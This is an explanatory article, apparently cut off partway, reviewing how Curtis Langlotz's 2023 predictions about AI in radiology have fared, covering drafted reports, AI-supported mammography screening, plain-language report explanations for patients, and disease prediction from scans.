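# Curtis Langlotz's ten predictions for AI in radiology and how they have fared

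## The essay and its ten predictions

Radiology uses images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and ultrasound, to find and treat disease. In October 2023 Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, published "The Future of AI and Informatics in Radiology: 10 Predictions" in *Radiology*, a journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Informatics here means the computer systems that store, move and display medical information. The predictions cover how radiologists read scans and write reports, what patients learn from those reports, and the rules, data and institutions behind the software. In 2016 several prominent people in computing and medicine had forecast that AI would soon take over the radiologist's job, and Langlotz had argued against them since at least 2017.

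### How a scan becomes a report

A doctor orders a scan, stating what kind the patient needs and why. The radiology department then picks a protocol, which specifies the machine's settings, the part of the body to cover, and whether to inject a contrast agent to make vessels or tumours stand out. A technologist runs the scanner. The images go to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), the software that stores scans and displays them to radiologists, and the scan joins a queue.

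A radiologist opens the scan, compares it with the patient's earlier ones, looks up the medical history and dictates a report into speech-recognition software, then corrects the text and signs it. The radiology report goes to the doctor who ordered the scan. It usually has a long section, the findings, which describes what the radiologist saw, and a short one, the impression, which answers the doctor's question. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, points out that wording and layout vary a good deal from one radiologist to the next. This variation makes reports hard for software to process.

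Much of the work is in moving between these steps. Imaging Technology News' *Transforming the Radiology Experience Through Integrated AI* (2026) describes radiologists switching all day between separate applications for images, clinical information, AI tools and dictation. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of the reporting-software company Rad AI, told Hardner (2026), in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, that manual reporting used to take 75% to 80% of a radiologist's day. His company sells software meant to reduce this work, so the figure may be too high.

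In the United States, patients also receive the signed report. The 21st Century Cures Act requires hospitals to give patients nearly immediate access to their electronic records, which most patients reach through an online portal. According to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026), patients now open nearly half of all radiology reports before the ordering doctor does. But radiologists still write for other doctors, so a patient who reads a report alone may understand little of it.

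### Langlotz and the centennial of *Radiology*

Langlotz has worked on most parts of this process. He holds a medical degree, a master's degree in AI and a doctorate in medical information science, all from Stanford. He spent 20 years on the faculty of the University of Pennsylvania before returning to Stanford in 2014. According to the career summary in Book (2024), he led the development of RadLex, a standard vocabulary for radiology, and wrote a textbook on writing radiology reports. He founded several health-software companies, including Montage Healthcare Solutions, which Nuance Communications bought in 2016. He directs Stanford's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging, and he became RSNA president in November 2023, a few weeks after the essay came out.

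Langlotz's essay was part of a series of editorials on the future of the field that marked the hundredth year of the journal *Radiology*. *Two radiology luminaries opine on the future of AI and imaging informatics*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, pairs it with an essay by Paul Chang of the University of Chicago. Chang wrote that surgeons and physicians used to begin their rounds in the radiology department because the films were there, and that they stopped coming once the PACS let them see images anywhere. He hoped that better software would bring radiologists back into the clinical team. Langlotz wanted most of his ten predictions to come true. In *My Turn*, a column he wrote as RSNA president, he also argued that earlier technology had isolated radiologists, and that AI could reverse this by saving them time and by explaining their reports to patients.

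### The forecasts of 2016 and Langlotz's reply

Four years earlier, Langlotz had answered much bleaker forecasts for radiologists. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, Langlotz (2019) wrote that the excitement peaked in 2016. Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that machine learning would displace much of the work of radiologists. Richard and Daniel Susskind argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that professional work is mostly routine once it is broken into its parts. Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist who founded Google Brain, suggested in *The Economist* that AI would replace radiologists before it replaced their executive assistants.

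The best-known forecast came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. At a conference in Toronto, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls no pushback from Rich Sutton or Yoshua Bengio, two other leading AI researchers who were on stage with Hinton. Gans also separates Hinton's prediction about machines from his advice about training, and the two have fared differently.

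The advice was bad, as radiologists are now in short supply. AuntMinnie's *SIIM* dates the remark to October 2016, so even the ten-year limit has passed. According to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, and the average salary in 2025 was $571,000. The prediction about machines has held up better. Knowable Magazine notes in a 2026 review of the forecast that AI now matches or beats radiologists on some tasks. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that Hinton has since conceded that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and was wrong about the speed, but he still thinks he was right about the direction.

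Langlotz began his 2019 reply with the history of computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on an image. In the 1990s American radiologists disagreed widely in their readings of mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. Congress arranged extra payment for using the software, and radiologists bought it in large numbers. Later research found no appreciable effect on their accuracy. Langlotz thought false alarms might be the reason, because users learn to ignore a program that marks too many harmless spots. He allowed that newer AI might raise fewer false alarms, but developers had tested it at only a few hospitals, and nobody knew how well it would work elsewhere.

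His second argument was about what he called the long tail. Most AI tools of the time looked for one disease or a handful. A standard catalogue of radiology lists nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and observations, with more than 50,000 causal links between them, and a radiologist has to recognise the rare entries as well as the common ones. This is a good reason to think AI won't replace radiologists outright, but a much weaker reason to think it won't take over particular tasks. A radiologist reading a screening mammogram is essentially looking only for signs of cancer, and software can do that without knowing the rest of the catalogue. The argument also depends on a limit of AI in 2019. By early 2024 Langlotz was telling Book about his laboratory's work on foundation models, which learn from large collections of scans and reports together and do not need a separate program for each disease.

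Langlotz next compared AI in radiology to automation in flying. An autopilot handles the tedious stretches, instruments condense large amounts of data, and alarms warn of trouble, but a trained pilot can look out of the window and overrule the system when a sensor fails. Langlotz expected AI to find lung nodules, measure tumours and plot organ volumes in the same way, and leave judgement to the radiologist. The comparison depends on the radiologist noticing when the AI is wrong, which is difficult when it is nearly always right and, unlike a cockpit instrument, provides no explanation for its output.

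He also cited bank tellers, whose numbers in the United States rose from 485,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002 while the number of cash machines grew from 60,000 to 352,000. His last figure, 638,000 tellers in 2018, was a projection, so the example is weaker for the most recent decade.

The editorial closes with the line for which Langlotz is best known: "Radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't." He first posted a version on Twitter in 2017 and repeated the line to Knowable Magazine in 2026. It is more a slogan than a forecast, because it has no date and leaves open how many radiologists will be needed. The 2023 essay is more specific, and on one point it goes further than the editorial. According to Reed Smith, Langlotz accepted in the essay that AI may someday replace human review of some images, such as screening mammograms.

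### The ten predictions and what would count as success

*The RSNA article's comments on the future of AI in radiology*, an interview with Evgeny Nikitin, head of the AI company Celsus, reproduces the essay's ten headings in order. The table paraphrases them. The headings don't include tests of success, so the right-hand column gives a proposed test for each.

| | Prediction | What would count as success |
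|---|---|---|
| 1 | Radiology will continue to lead medicine in AI | Radiology has more AI products on the market, and more in daily use, than any other specialty |
| 2 | Virtual assistants will draft reports and address burnout | Radiologists in ordinary practice start most reports from an AI draft, finish sooner without more errors, and report less burnout in surveys |
| 3 | An intelligent "cockpit" for reading scans will become as pervasive as email | Nearly every radiologist works in one program that joins images, AI results and reporting |
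| 4 | Highly sensitive AI will reduce the need for people to read scans | Hospitals or screening programmes cut the number of human readings and miss no more disease than before |
| 5 | Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can rephrase it, will transform patients' understanding of radiology | Most patients can get an accurate plain-language explanation with their report, and controlled studies find that they understand more |
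| 6 | Multimodal AI, which combines scans with other data such as laboratory results and medical history, will discover new uses for scans | Doctors act on information that they could not previously get from a scan, and patients do better for it |
| 7 | Online image exchange, which sends scans over a network instead of on a disc, will cut health care costs by over $200 million a year | Hospitals largely give up discs, and an independent estimate finds savings above that sum |
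| 8 | Reformed regulations will speed up AI-based improvements in care | Regulators change their rules, and better AI reaches patients sooner than it did under the old ones |
| 9 | A widely available petabyte-scale image database will unleash unbiased AI | Outside researchers can use a collection of at least a petabyte (a million gigabytes), and AI trained on it works about equally well for different groups of patients |
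| 10 | Flexible, collaborative academic organisations will lead AI innovation | Universities and their hospitals, more than companies, produce the methods and tools that change practice |

Only the seventh heading gives a number for a result. The ninth also contains a number, but it measures the size of the database, not the fairness of the resulting AI. The third sets a rough but demanding standard by using email as the comparison, since almost everyone who works at a computer uses it.

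None of the headings has a date, so by December 2026, three years on, a prediction can be well advanced or badly stalled, but it cannot strictly have failed. Langlotz's later research includes a forecast that will be easier to check, in 2030. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, which he and colleagues published in December 2025, estimates the effect of AI task by task and concludes that radiologists are unlikely to lose jobs to it in the next five years.

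The remaining headings use words such as "lead", "transform" and "accelerate", and the verdict can depend on how one reads them. If "lead" means having the most products, the first prediction is nearly safe, because radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But FDA clearance is permission to sell a device, and hospitals may buy few of the products or leave them unused. "Address" in the second prediction is even vaguer, since a tool might address burnout without reducing it. The second and ninth predictions also contain two claims each, and the first claim could come true without the second.

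The fourth prediction needs the most care to interpret. Sensitivity is the share of scans with disease that a reader, human or machine, flags. If software flags nearly every scan with disease, the scans it leaves unflagged are very likely normal, and a person might not need to look at them. Such software usually also raises more false alarms among healthy patients. In the boldest version, autonomous reading, AI issues the result and no radiologist sees the scan. But Langlotz's heading mentions only a reduced need for human reading, so a screening programme that replaced one of the two radiologists reading each mammogram with a machine would also fulfil the prediction. Either outcome falls far short of what Hinton forecast.

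Langlotz has had a financial stake in AI for radiology. In the 2019 editorial, published four years before the essay, he disclosed a consulting fee for serving on the advisory board of whiterabbit.ai, which develops AI for breast imaging, and stock options in whiterabbit.ai, Nines.ai, GalileoCDS and Bunker Hill. He also disclosed AI research contracts from GE, Philips and Siemens, which make scanners and their software. His academic posts are relevant too, particularly to the last two predictions. He runs a university AI centre and is a principal investigator of the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, an open database with images from more than 100,000 COVID-19 patients.

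## Drafted reports, the reading workstation and AI that reads alone

Langlotz's second, third and fourth predictions describe parts of one workflow. In Reed Smith's summary of the essay, software chooses the protocol before the scan. By the time the scan reaches the radiologist's queue, software has also summarised the patient's history, measured the organs, marked possible abnormalities and drafted the report. The radiologist corrects the draft by voice, or clicks on the image and picks from a list of suggested findings. All of this happens in one cloud-based program, the "cockpit". AI might eventually read some scans alone.

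### How much time each step could save

Two years after the essay, Langlotz estimated how much work each step would save radiologists over the next five years. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* uses published measurements where they exist and his own judgement where they don't. These are its central assumptions:

| Step | What the AI does | Assumed effect on radiologists' work |
|---|---|---|
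| Protocol | Chooses how to perform the scan | 60% less time on protocols |
| History | Summarises the patient's record | 2% less reading time, and 30% less time conferring with technologists and ordering doctors |
| Measurement | Adds findings that radiologists usually leave out, such as calcium in the heart's arteries | 2% more reading time for CT and X-rays |
| Detection | Marks possible abnormalities | 5% less reading time for X-rays, no change for other scans |
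| Drafting | Writes a draft report | 20% less reading time |
| Clearing | Passes normal scans without a radiologist | 50% less reading of mammograms, 40% less of X-rays, 3% less of other scans |

Performing and reading scans takes up two-thirds of a radiologist's time in this model, so cutting that time by 20% with drafts saves about 13% of the working day. The 60% cut in protocol time saves only about 3%. The two-thirds figure is shaky because it averages two small observational studies, one of which followed a single trainee.

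Altogether, the model predicts that radiologists will need 33% fewer hours for the same work, with a range of 14% to 49%. Most of the saving comes from using AI to draft reports and clear normal scans. Langlotz thinks the real effect will probably be smaller, since few hospitals will adopt every tool. He also expects growth in the number of scans to absorb the saving.

The detection tools that make up much of today's market save radiologists very little time. In July 2026 Langlotz told Hardner that detection and triage algorithms can even slow radiologists down, "because we need to track down all of the detections" and decide which are real. Triage software moves urgent scans up the queue, which reorders the work without reducing it.

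Faster reports may not help patients much either. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* covers a study of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, in which AI improved neither efficiency nor outcomes. Reports took about half an hour by day and two hours at night, but a score of the patients' lung health did not differ significantly between shifts. Li, the researcher, concluded that report speed was probably not limiting outcomes. She thought triage could still help in hospitals with longer delays.

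### Drafts from dictation and drafts from images

Products that "draft the report" do one of two different jobs. Some write only the impression, using findings that the radiologist has already dictated. Rad AI sells one that imitates each radiologist's wording. Hardner reports that it saves about an hour per nine-hour shift, though that figure comes from the vendor. Such software can misstate the dictated findings, but a radiologist has still checked the images for disease.

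Other products draft the report from the image, so the AI makes the first reading. In *The RSNA article's comments on the future of AI in radiology*, Evgeny Nikitin of Celsus describes the essay's version of this, in which image-analysis networks find the abnormalities and a language model turns their output into prose. Nikitin saw little advantage in this over fixed rules for generating text and worried that a language model would invent details.

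The best evidence on reports drafted from images comes from Northwestern University's 12-hospital health system. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues published *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* in *JAMA Network Open* in June 2025. They tested a model that drafts reports for X-rays of any part of the body. The model receives the new X-ray, one earlier X-ray and the reason for the examination. It typically produces a draft in three seconds, and the draft appears in the reporting software the radiologists already use.

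The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with a draft against 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they had the tool. The average time fell by 15.5%, from 189 seconds to 160. A control group of radiologists who did not use the drafts got no faster over the same period, so a general speed-up at the hospitals probably doesn't explain the difference.

In a blind review of 800 reports, the radiologists' colleagues found no difference in clinical accuracy between those that had begun as drafts and those that had not. Radiologists later corrected 17 reports that had begun as drafts and 16 that had not, though this counts only the errors that someone noticed. Their edits before signing came to 31% of the draft's word count for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for a typical X-ray of another part of the body.

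The study was not randomised, and it included only radiologists who had used the drafts at least ten times. This excludes anyone who quickly gave up the tool, which probably makes the saving look larger than it would be across a whole department. Several of the researchers have also applied for patents. Langlotz assumes 20%, more than the 15% he cites for X-rays, because he expects larger gains on CT and MRI.

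A separate part of the study shows the risk of a radiologist signing a draft without checking it. Huang and colleagues used software to search the draft reports of 97,651 X-rays for unexpected cases of pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. The software caught 24 of the 33 cases that needed urgent attention. In the other nine, the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. Radiologists had described eight of those nine as small, suspected or uncertain.

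But the drafts also caught cases that people had missed. In one case, a preliminary reading overlooked a large pneumothorax, and the emergency department sent the patient home, then called them back six hours later. The software produced its flags within about half a minute of the scan but did not send them to doctors during the trial.

The second prediction also covers burnout, which Huang and colleagues did not measure and left for longer studies. Saving half a minute per X-ray relieves a radiologist only if the department doesn't fill the time with more X-rays, and Langlotz's own model predicts, roughly, that it will. But he thinks AI could make the job more pleasant by slowing the growth in workload and taking over dull tasks such as measuring tumours.

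Drafting reports from images is not yet the normal way to write them. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* found that most reporting tools standardise terms, extract data or fill in templates, and leave the impression to the radiologist. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, published in April 2026, warns that fully automatic models still make occasional factual errors and leave things out.

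### The reading workstation

Northwestern's drafts arrived inside existing software, as the third prediction requires, but many other AI tools are not integrated this way. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist opening a chest CT with a suspected lung nodule. One AI tool writes its findings into the PACS, another posts a risk score in its own worklist, and a third requires a separate login. The tools use different definitions of "urgent" and deliver their results at different times.

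Lior Eshel, head of the software company TestDynamics, told the magazine that the first AI tool a hospital buys usually makes a real difference, but the second brings a smaller gain, along with another integration and another stream of alerts. His company sells a platform that combines the output of such tools, so he has reason to stress the problem. Applied Radiology's *From Pixels to Partners* (2025) also compares the reading room to a jetliner's cockpit, but because of its clutter, with several screens, many open tabs from the patient's record, and new and old scans side by side.

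Part of the difficulty is how AI tools deliver their results. In 2023 Nikitin said all of Celsus's hospital connections used a structured report plus a copy of the scan with the markings drawn on it. The copies take up expensive storage. Markings drawn into the image are also hard to edit, whereas Langlotz's cockpit lets the radiologist change a measurement with a click. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, can store outlines and labels separately from the picture, but Nikitin found little interest in using it that way. Some of his customers also insisted on running the software on their own machines rather than in the cloud.

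Email spread partly because every mail program can read messages from every other. AI tools for radiology are far less compatible. The FDA has cleared more than 1,500 algorithms, and each one a hospital buys can add another window to the screen. A radiologist who needs a separate login to see a risk score does not have the cockpit that Langlotz described. The evidence on this problem comes mostly from the trade press and from people who sell a remedy, so it doesn't show how many hospitals have solved it.

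### AI in breast screening

The fourth prediction has much better evidence, most of it from mammography. In screening, AI can support radiologists who still read every scan, replace one of two radiologists, or read alone. Results for one role are weak evidence about the others.

Sweden's MASAI trial tested AI as support for radiologists, who still read every mammogram. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported reading and 52,872 to Sweden's standard reading by two radiologists between April 2021 and December 2022. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that a commercial program scored each mammogram in the AI-supported group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist, instead of the usual two, read those scored 1 to 9,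 which were most of them, and two read those scored 10.

The 2026 review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The number of readings fell by 44.2%, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's final results therefore concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, reports 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that this difference was not statistically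 significant. Headlines saying that AI "cuts" interval cancers therefore overstate the result. The trial was designed to test non-inferiority, meaning whether AI-supported screening was worse than the standard by more than a set margin, and found that it was not.

Other results favour AI more clearly. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (80.5%) than with standard reading (73.8%), and epocrates gives a specificity of 98.5% for both groups. The panel notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful. MASAI passes the test proposed for the fourth prediction, fewer human readings with no more missed disease, at least in one country's programme and with one AI product.

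The ScreenTrustCAD trial compared the other two roles. According to the review, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Both results were non-inferior. But the trial used a paired design, in which AI and radiologists judged the same mammograms, so the result for AI alone is an estimate of what it would have caught. The trial did not test sending women home based on AI's reading alone.

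England is now testing AI in place of the second reader on a much larger scale. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the £10 million programme began in November and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The trial has 30 screening sites, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026).

These savings depend on each mammogram normally having two readers, one of whom AI can replace. South Korea's screening programme uses one radiologist per mammogram. In the AI-STREAM study there, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without, but a radiologist still had to read every scan. The United States does not rely on double reading either, so a cut as large as Sweden's would require AI to read some mammograms alone.

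### Clearing normal scans

Langlotz told Orenstein (2025), in *Getting Along With AI*, that in some screening settings it may be best for AI to work without human oversight when a scan is "almost certainly normal". It is hard to show that the cleared scans are normal, and the most commonly quoted figure can be misleading.

When a disease is rare, almost any group of scans is nearly free of it, so a high cancer-free rate among the scans AI clears is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 screening scans show cancer, and that AI clears 6,000 scans and misses 2% of the cancers, or about one. The cleared group is then 99.98% cancer-free, but 6,000 scans chosen at random would contain about 36 cancers and still be 99.4% cancer-free. It is more useful to compare the one missed cancer with the 36 expected by chance, and to ask whether a radiologist would have found it.

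A real program did worse than this invented one. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* is a retrospective study of the scores that a commercial program gave to mammograms. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found by screening the top score, 10. A clinic that cleared everything below 10 would have missed the other 6.5%, or about four of the 60 cancers in the example. Clearing only scans with lower scores would miss fewer cancers but leave radiologists with more scans to read. But the program also gave the top score to 44.5% of the interval cancers, which the original screening had not caught. AI reading alone might therefore miss some cancers that screening now finds but catch others that it doesn't.

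AI could save radiologists a lot of work on chest X-rays because hospitals take so many of them. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* cites studies in which AI could clear as many as 40% of outpatient X-rays. Nikitin reports that Celsus's own service processed more than 60,000 chest screening X-rays in 2023 and automatically labelled 67% of them normal, with a sensitivity of 99.93% and about 15 to 20 confirmed mistakes. These figures are consistent only if the 99.93% refers to all the X-rays rather than those with disease. Calculating the true sensitivity would require the number of X-rays that showed disease, which he does not give.

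Langlotz warns that plans to leave normal scans to AI may meet strong resistance, and such plans also face legal limits. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees AI at a large practice, told Orenstein that patients do not want AI systems to handle their care autonomously.

General models may change what AI can read alone. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, who co-founded a company that builds them, told Orenstein that they could look for hundreds of findings in a single scan. That would answer part of Langlotz's 2019 argument about the long tail of rare diseases. The warning about factual errors in automatic reports dates from early 2026, and general models have improved quickly since then, so they may already be more capable than it suggests.

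### What the radiologist adds

Langlotz's main reason for keeping the radiologist is that people and machines make different mistakes. He gave Knowable Magazine the example of an AI tool that finds 95% of the lung nodules on chest CTs, while radiologists find 90%. Langlotz argues against replacing the radiologists, as some would on those figures, because a radiologist will catch some of the 5% that the machine missed.

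How much this helps depends on how much the misses overlap. Suppose the AI misses 50 of 1,000 nodules. If the radiologist's misses are independent of the AI's, the radiologist finds 90% of those 50, or 45, and the pair finds 995, or 99.5%. If the radiologist finds none of the 50, the pair stays at 95%. The actual rate is probably in between, because small, faint nodules are hard for both.

This range holds only if the radiologist accepts every correct mark the AI makes. If their misses are unrelated, the AI finds 95 nodules that the radiologist would have overlooked. If the radiologist dismisses half of these as false alarms, the pair's total falls from 995 to about 947, slightly below the 950 that the AI finds alone. A radiologist who trusts the AI and stops searching the unmarked parts of the scan can also miss the 45 nodules they would have added to the AI's total.

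Radiologists sometimes trust AI too much and sometimes too little. Automation bias means accepting a machine's answer over one's own better judgement, while Rajpurkar calls the opposite error, dismissing the machine's correct findings, "automation neglect". Knowable Magazine describes a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's answer was wrong. That result weakens Langlotz's 2019 comparison of AI with an autopilot.

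Rajpurkar concludes that radiologists and AI should often divide the scans between them instead of reading the same ones together. Langlotz acknowledges that in a few recent studies AI alone did better than AI with an expert, but he thinks those results show a need for training. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, more than a quarter of doctors said they had received no training on AI, and only 11% said they had received a lot. Kottler suggests tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the software and talking to any who agree too often, such as one who accepts 99% of the answers from a tool that is right 95% of the time.

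A 2026 study of 32,501 scans for lung clots supports Langlotz. The radiologists were usually right when they overruled the AI, and they found many clots that it had missed. DOTmed reports that radiologists who had the AI's results reached a sensitivity of 99.2%. When the AI flagged a clot and the radiologist disagreed, expert reviewers sided with the radiologist 85.6% of the time. When the radiologist reported a clot that the AI had not flagged, the reviewers sided with the radiologist 89.8% of the time.

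The reviewers also agreed with the AI in about one in seven of the cases where only the AI had flagged a clot, so radiologists left out some real clots despite the warning. Reviewing disagreements cannot identify clots that both the AI and the radiologists missed, and the reported figures include no comparison with radiologists working without AI.

*Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* compares reports from before and after a hospital introduced AI. It covers clots on scans taken for other reasons, which a radiologist may not be looking for. Detection of these clots rose from 0.35% to 0.63% of scans, even though the AI caught only 65.6% of the clots on the scans it analysed. A program with that sensitivity would be dangerous reading alone, but it can still help a radiologist who continues to check for clots.

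## Explaining reports to patients, finding new uses for scans and exchanging images online

Langlotz's fifth, sixth and seventh predictions concern what happens to a scan after the radiologist has signed the report. Patients would get an explanation they could understand, software would find signs of disease that nobody was looking for, and hospitals would exchange images over a network.

### Why patients see the report first

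US patients can now often read a radiology report before a doctor can explain it to them. Amin, Khosla and colleagues explain why in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Patient Understanding of Radiology Reports* (2023). Many practices used to hold reports back so that the ordering doctor could plan the next step before the patient saw an alarming result. The 21st Century Cures Act's rules against "information blocking" gave patients access to their imaging reports from April 2021 and to the rest of their electronic records from October 2022, with some exceptions. Many practices then dropped the delay, and some began to get more phone calls.

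A signed report now reaches the patient's portal and the doctor's inbox at about the same time. This shortens the wait for patients, whose doctors may have dozens of results to read, but *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* warns that an ambiguous result can make patients more anxious and send them to the internet or their relatives for an answer. Other countries face the same problem. *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* notes that Italians can read their reports in a national electronic record.

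Most radiology reports are too hard for patients to understand. Amin and colleagues cite an analysis of 97,052 reports with an average reading level of grade 13, roughly the first year of university. Only 4.2% were at or below grade 8, the average American's reading level. In a smaller study, 104 patients rated their understanding of sample reports at a median of 2.5 out of 5, although 63% had a college degree. Jargon can also make an illness seem more serious than it is and lead patients to favour more aggressive treatment.

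### How an LLM rewrites a report

An LLM can produce a plain version of a report in seconds. The hospital's software or the patient gives it the report and an instruction, such as to write for a 13-year-old and add no medical advice. For example, a report on an abdominal CT might read, "6 mm hypodensity in the liver, too small to characterise, probably a cyst; attention on follow-up." A good explanation would be, "Your liver has a small dark spot. It is too small to identify for certain, but it is probably a harmless pocket of fluid. A radiologist should look at it again on your next scan."

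If the model drops "too small to characterise" and tells her that she has a harmless cyst, it presents a probable finding as a definite diagnosis, and she may decide that she doesn't need her next scan. If it explains "hypodensity" by listing everything that can look dark in a liver, including cancer, it frightens her about something that the radiologist thought was probably harmless. "Attention on follow-up" is even harder to explain, because radiologists usually mean that someone should check the spot on the next scan the patient has anyway, but the literal meaning suggests that she needs an extra one. Each of these explanations could read smoothly, and a patient who needs the explanation is unlikely to spot the mistake. A tool that works only from the text will also repeat any error in the report.

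### What studies of the explanations found

Stanford's tool, RadGPT, explains individual concepts in a report that a radiologist has already dictated. According to Stanford HAI's *New large language model helps patients understand their radiology reports*, the team took five concepts from each of 30 reports and produced an explanation of each concept, along with three questions a patient might ask and their answers. Five radiologists reviewed the explanations and concluded that RadGPT was unlikely to invent facts or cause harm. Allegretto reports in *'RadGPT' may help patients understand radiology reports* that the radiologists' ratings, published in June 2025, were high. But radiologists already know what the terms mean, so their ratings are evidence that the explanations were accurate but don't show whether patients understood them.

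Other researchers have asked patients how well they understand their reports. AuntMinnie's *Large language models help patients understand radiology reports* covers a study in which every group could read the standard report in the hospital's portal and some groups also received an explanation. One group received explanations from Scanslated, a commercial program that turns a report into a web page for patients. That group had about three times the odds of reporting a higher level of understanding, and a combination of approaches raised the odds about fivefold. These are self-ratings, though, and someone who has read a falsely reassuring explanation may also feel well informed. The explanations did not significantly reduce the need to look things up online.

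In the same study, 41 of the 51 summaries written by an LLM needed editing before patients could see them, usually to remove suggestions about prognosis, treatment or cause. *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* notes that accurate translations have not become routine because of the staff time they need. An LLM saves much less of that time if someone has to correct most of its summaries.

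Stanford and Duke have offered explanations on a larger scale. According to RT Medical, they added a plain-language version to every children's imaging report in their portals for scans between January 2024 and November 2025, and families understood more. They too used Scanslated's software, which RT Medical describes as a classification algorithm. Some of the best results with patients may therefore come from a more constrained technique than the LLMs in Langlotz's prediction.

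*Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026) tested three LLMs on 320 reports and then ran a clinical test with 800 patients. All three made the reports significantly more readable. Researchers at Emory University tested an app with 100 outpatients in the summer of 2025. According to RT Medical, the early results suggest that an LLM can translate a report without distorting it, as long as a doctor oversees the process.

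In these studies, a hospital or research team chose the model and wrote the instruction. A patient who pastes a report into a public chatbot has neither safeguard, and nobody checks the answer. The patient may also leave out why the doctor ordered the scan, and Amin and colleagues found that LLMs simplify reports better when they have more context. They cite an early test of ChatGPT in which about one in 31 explanations of CT reports contained incorrect information and about one in ten left something out. About one in 15 explanations of MRI reports contained an error. Those figures date from 2023, and today's much more capable models probably make fewer mistakes. But patients can also ask a chatbot how long they have to live or whether they need surgery, the kind of content hospital staff were removing from the summaries.

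Almost anyone can use a public chatbot, whatever their local hospital provides. Most patients can therefore already get a plain-language explanation, as the fifth prediction requires, but often from a tool their hospital does not control.

Langlotz's essay, as quoted by Reed Smith, went further and predicted that explanations "will bring radiologists and patients closer together". Langlotz told Stanford HAI that patients who understand their records will ask better questions. But they may ask the doctor who ordered the scan, and a good explanation removes one reason to call anyone. The gains so far are in readability and understanding, which can improve without patients speaking to a radiologist. Amin and colleagues list more direct ways to connect patients with radiologists, such as printing the radiologist's phone number on the report or offering a consultation straight after the scan.

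### Predicting disease from existing scans

The sixth prediction depends on linking scans from several years ago to health records that show which patients later developed a disease. A model learns which patterns in the images tend to precede the disease, and researchers then test it on scans from other patients. Researchers don't have to specify the patterns in advance, so the model may use features that radiologists do not describe in their reports.

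Multimodal AI combines scans with other data about the same patient. Langlotz told Book that the real power would come from combining images with genetic data, laboratory results, doctors' notes and readings from wearable devices. Evgeny Nikitin of Celsus was also interested, but said in *The RSNA article's comments on the future of AI in radiology* that pairs of images and reports were the closest thing to such data available in sufficient quantity. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues (2023) combined scans and records, using 8,139 abdominal CT examinations at Stanford. Their models matched and sometimes outperformed standard clinical risk scores at predicting ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart.

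Breast cancer is the best-known case. In *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk* (2021), Yala, Mikhael and colleagues trained a model called Mirai on mammograms from Massachusetts General Hospital. Among women in the hospital's test group who developed breast cancer within five years, Mirai had rated 41.5% as high-risk, compared with 22.9% for a standard calculator based on facts such as age and family history. Some of Mirai's success is probably early detection rather than prediction, because a tumour diagnosed a year later may already be faintly visible in the image.

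In a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, software selected women who had high scores of this kind but normal-looking mammograms, and the researchers randomly offered some of them an MRI scan. Salim and colleagues (2024) reported 36 cancers in 559 women scanned, or about one in 16, which is a high yield for women who had just had a normal result. Because the 2024 results counted only cancers found, they cannot show whether the extra scans prevented advanced disease or deaths.

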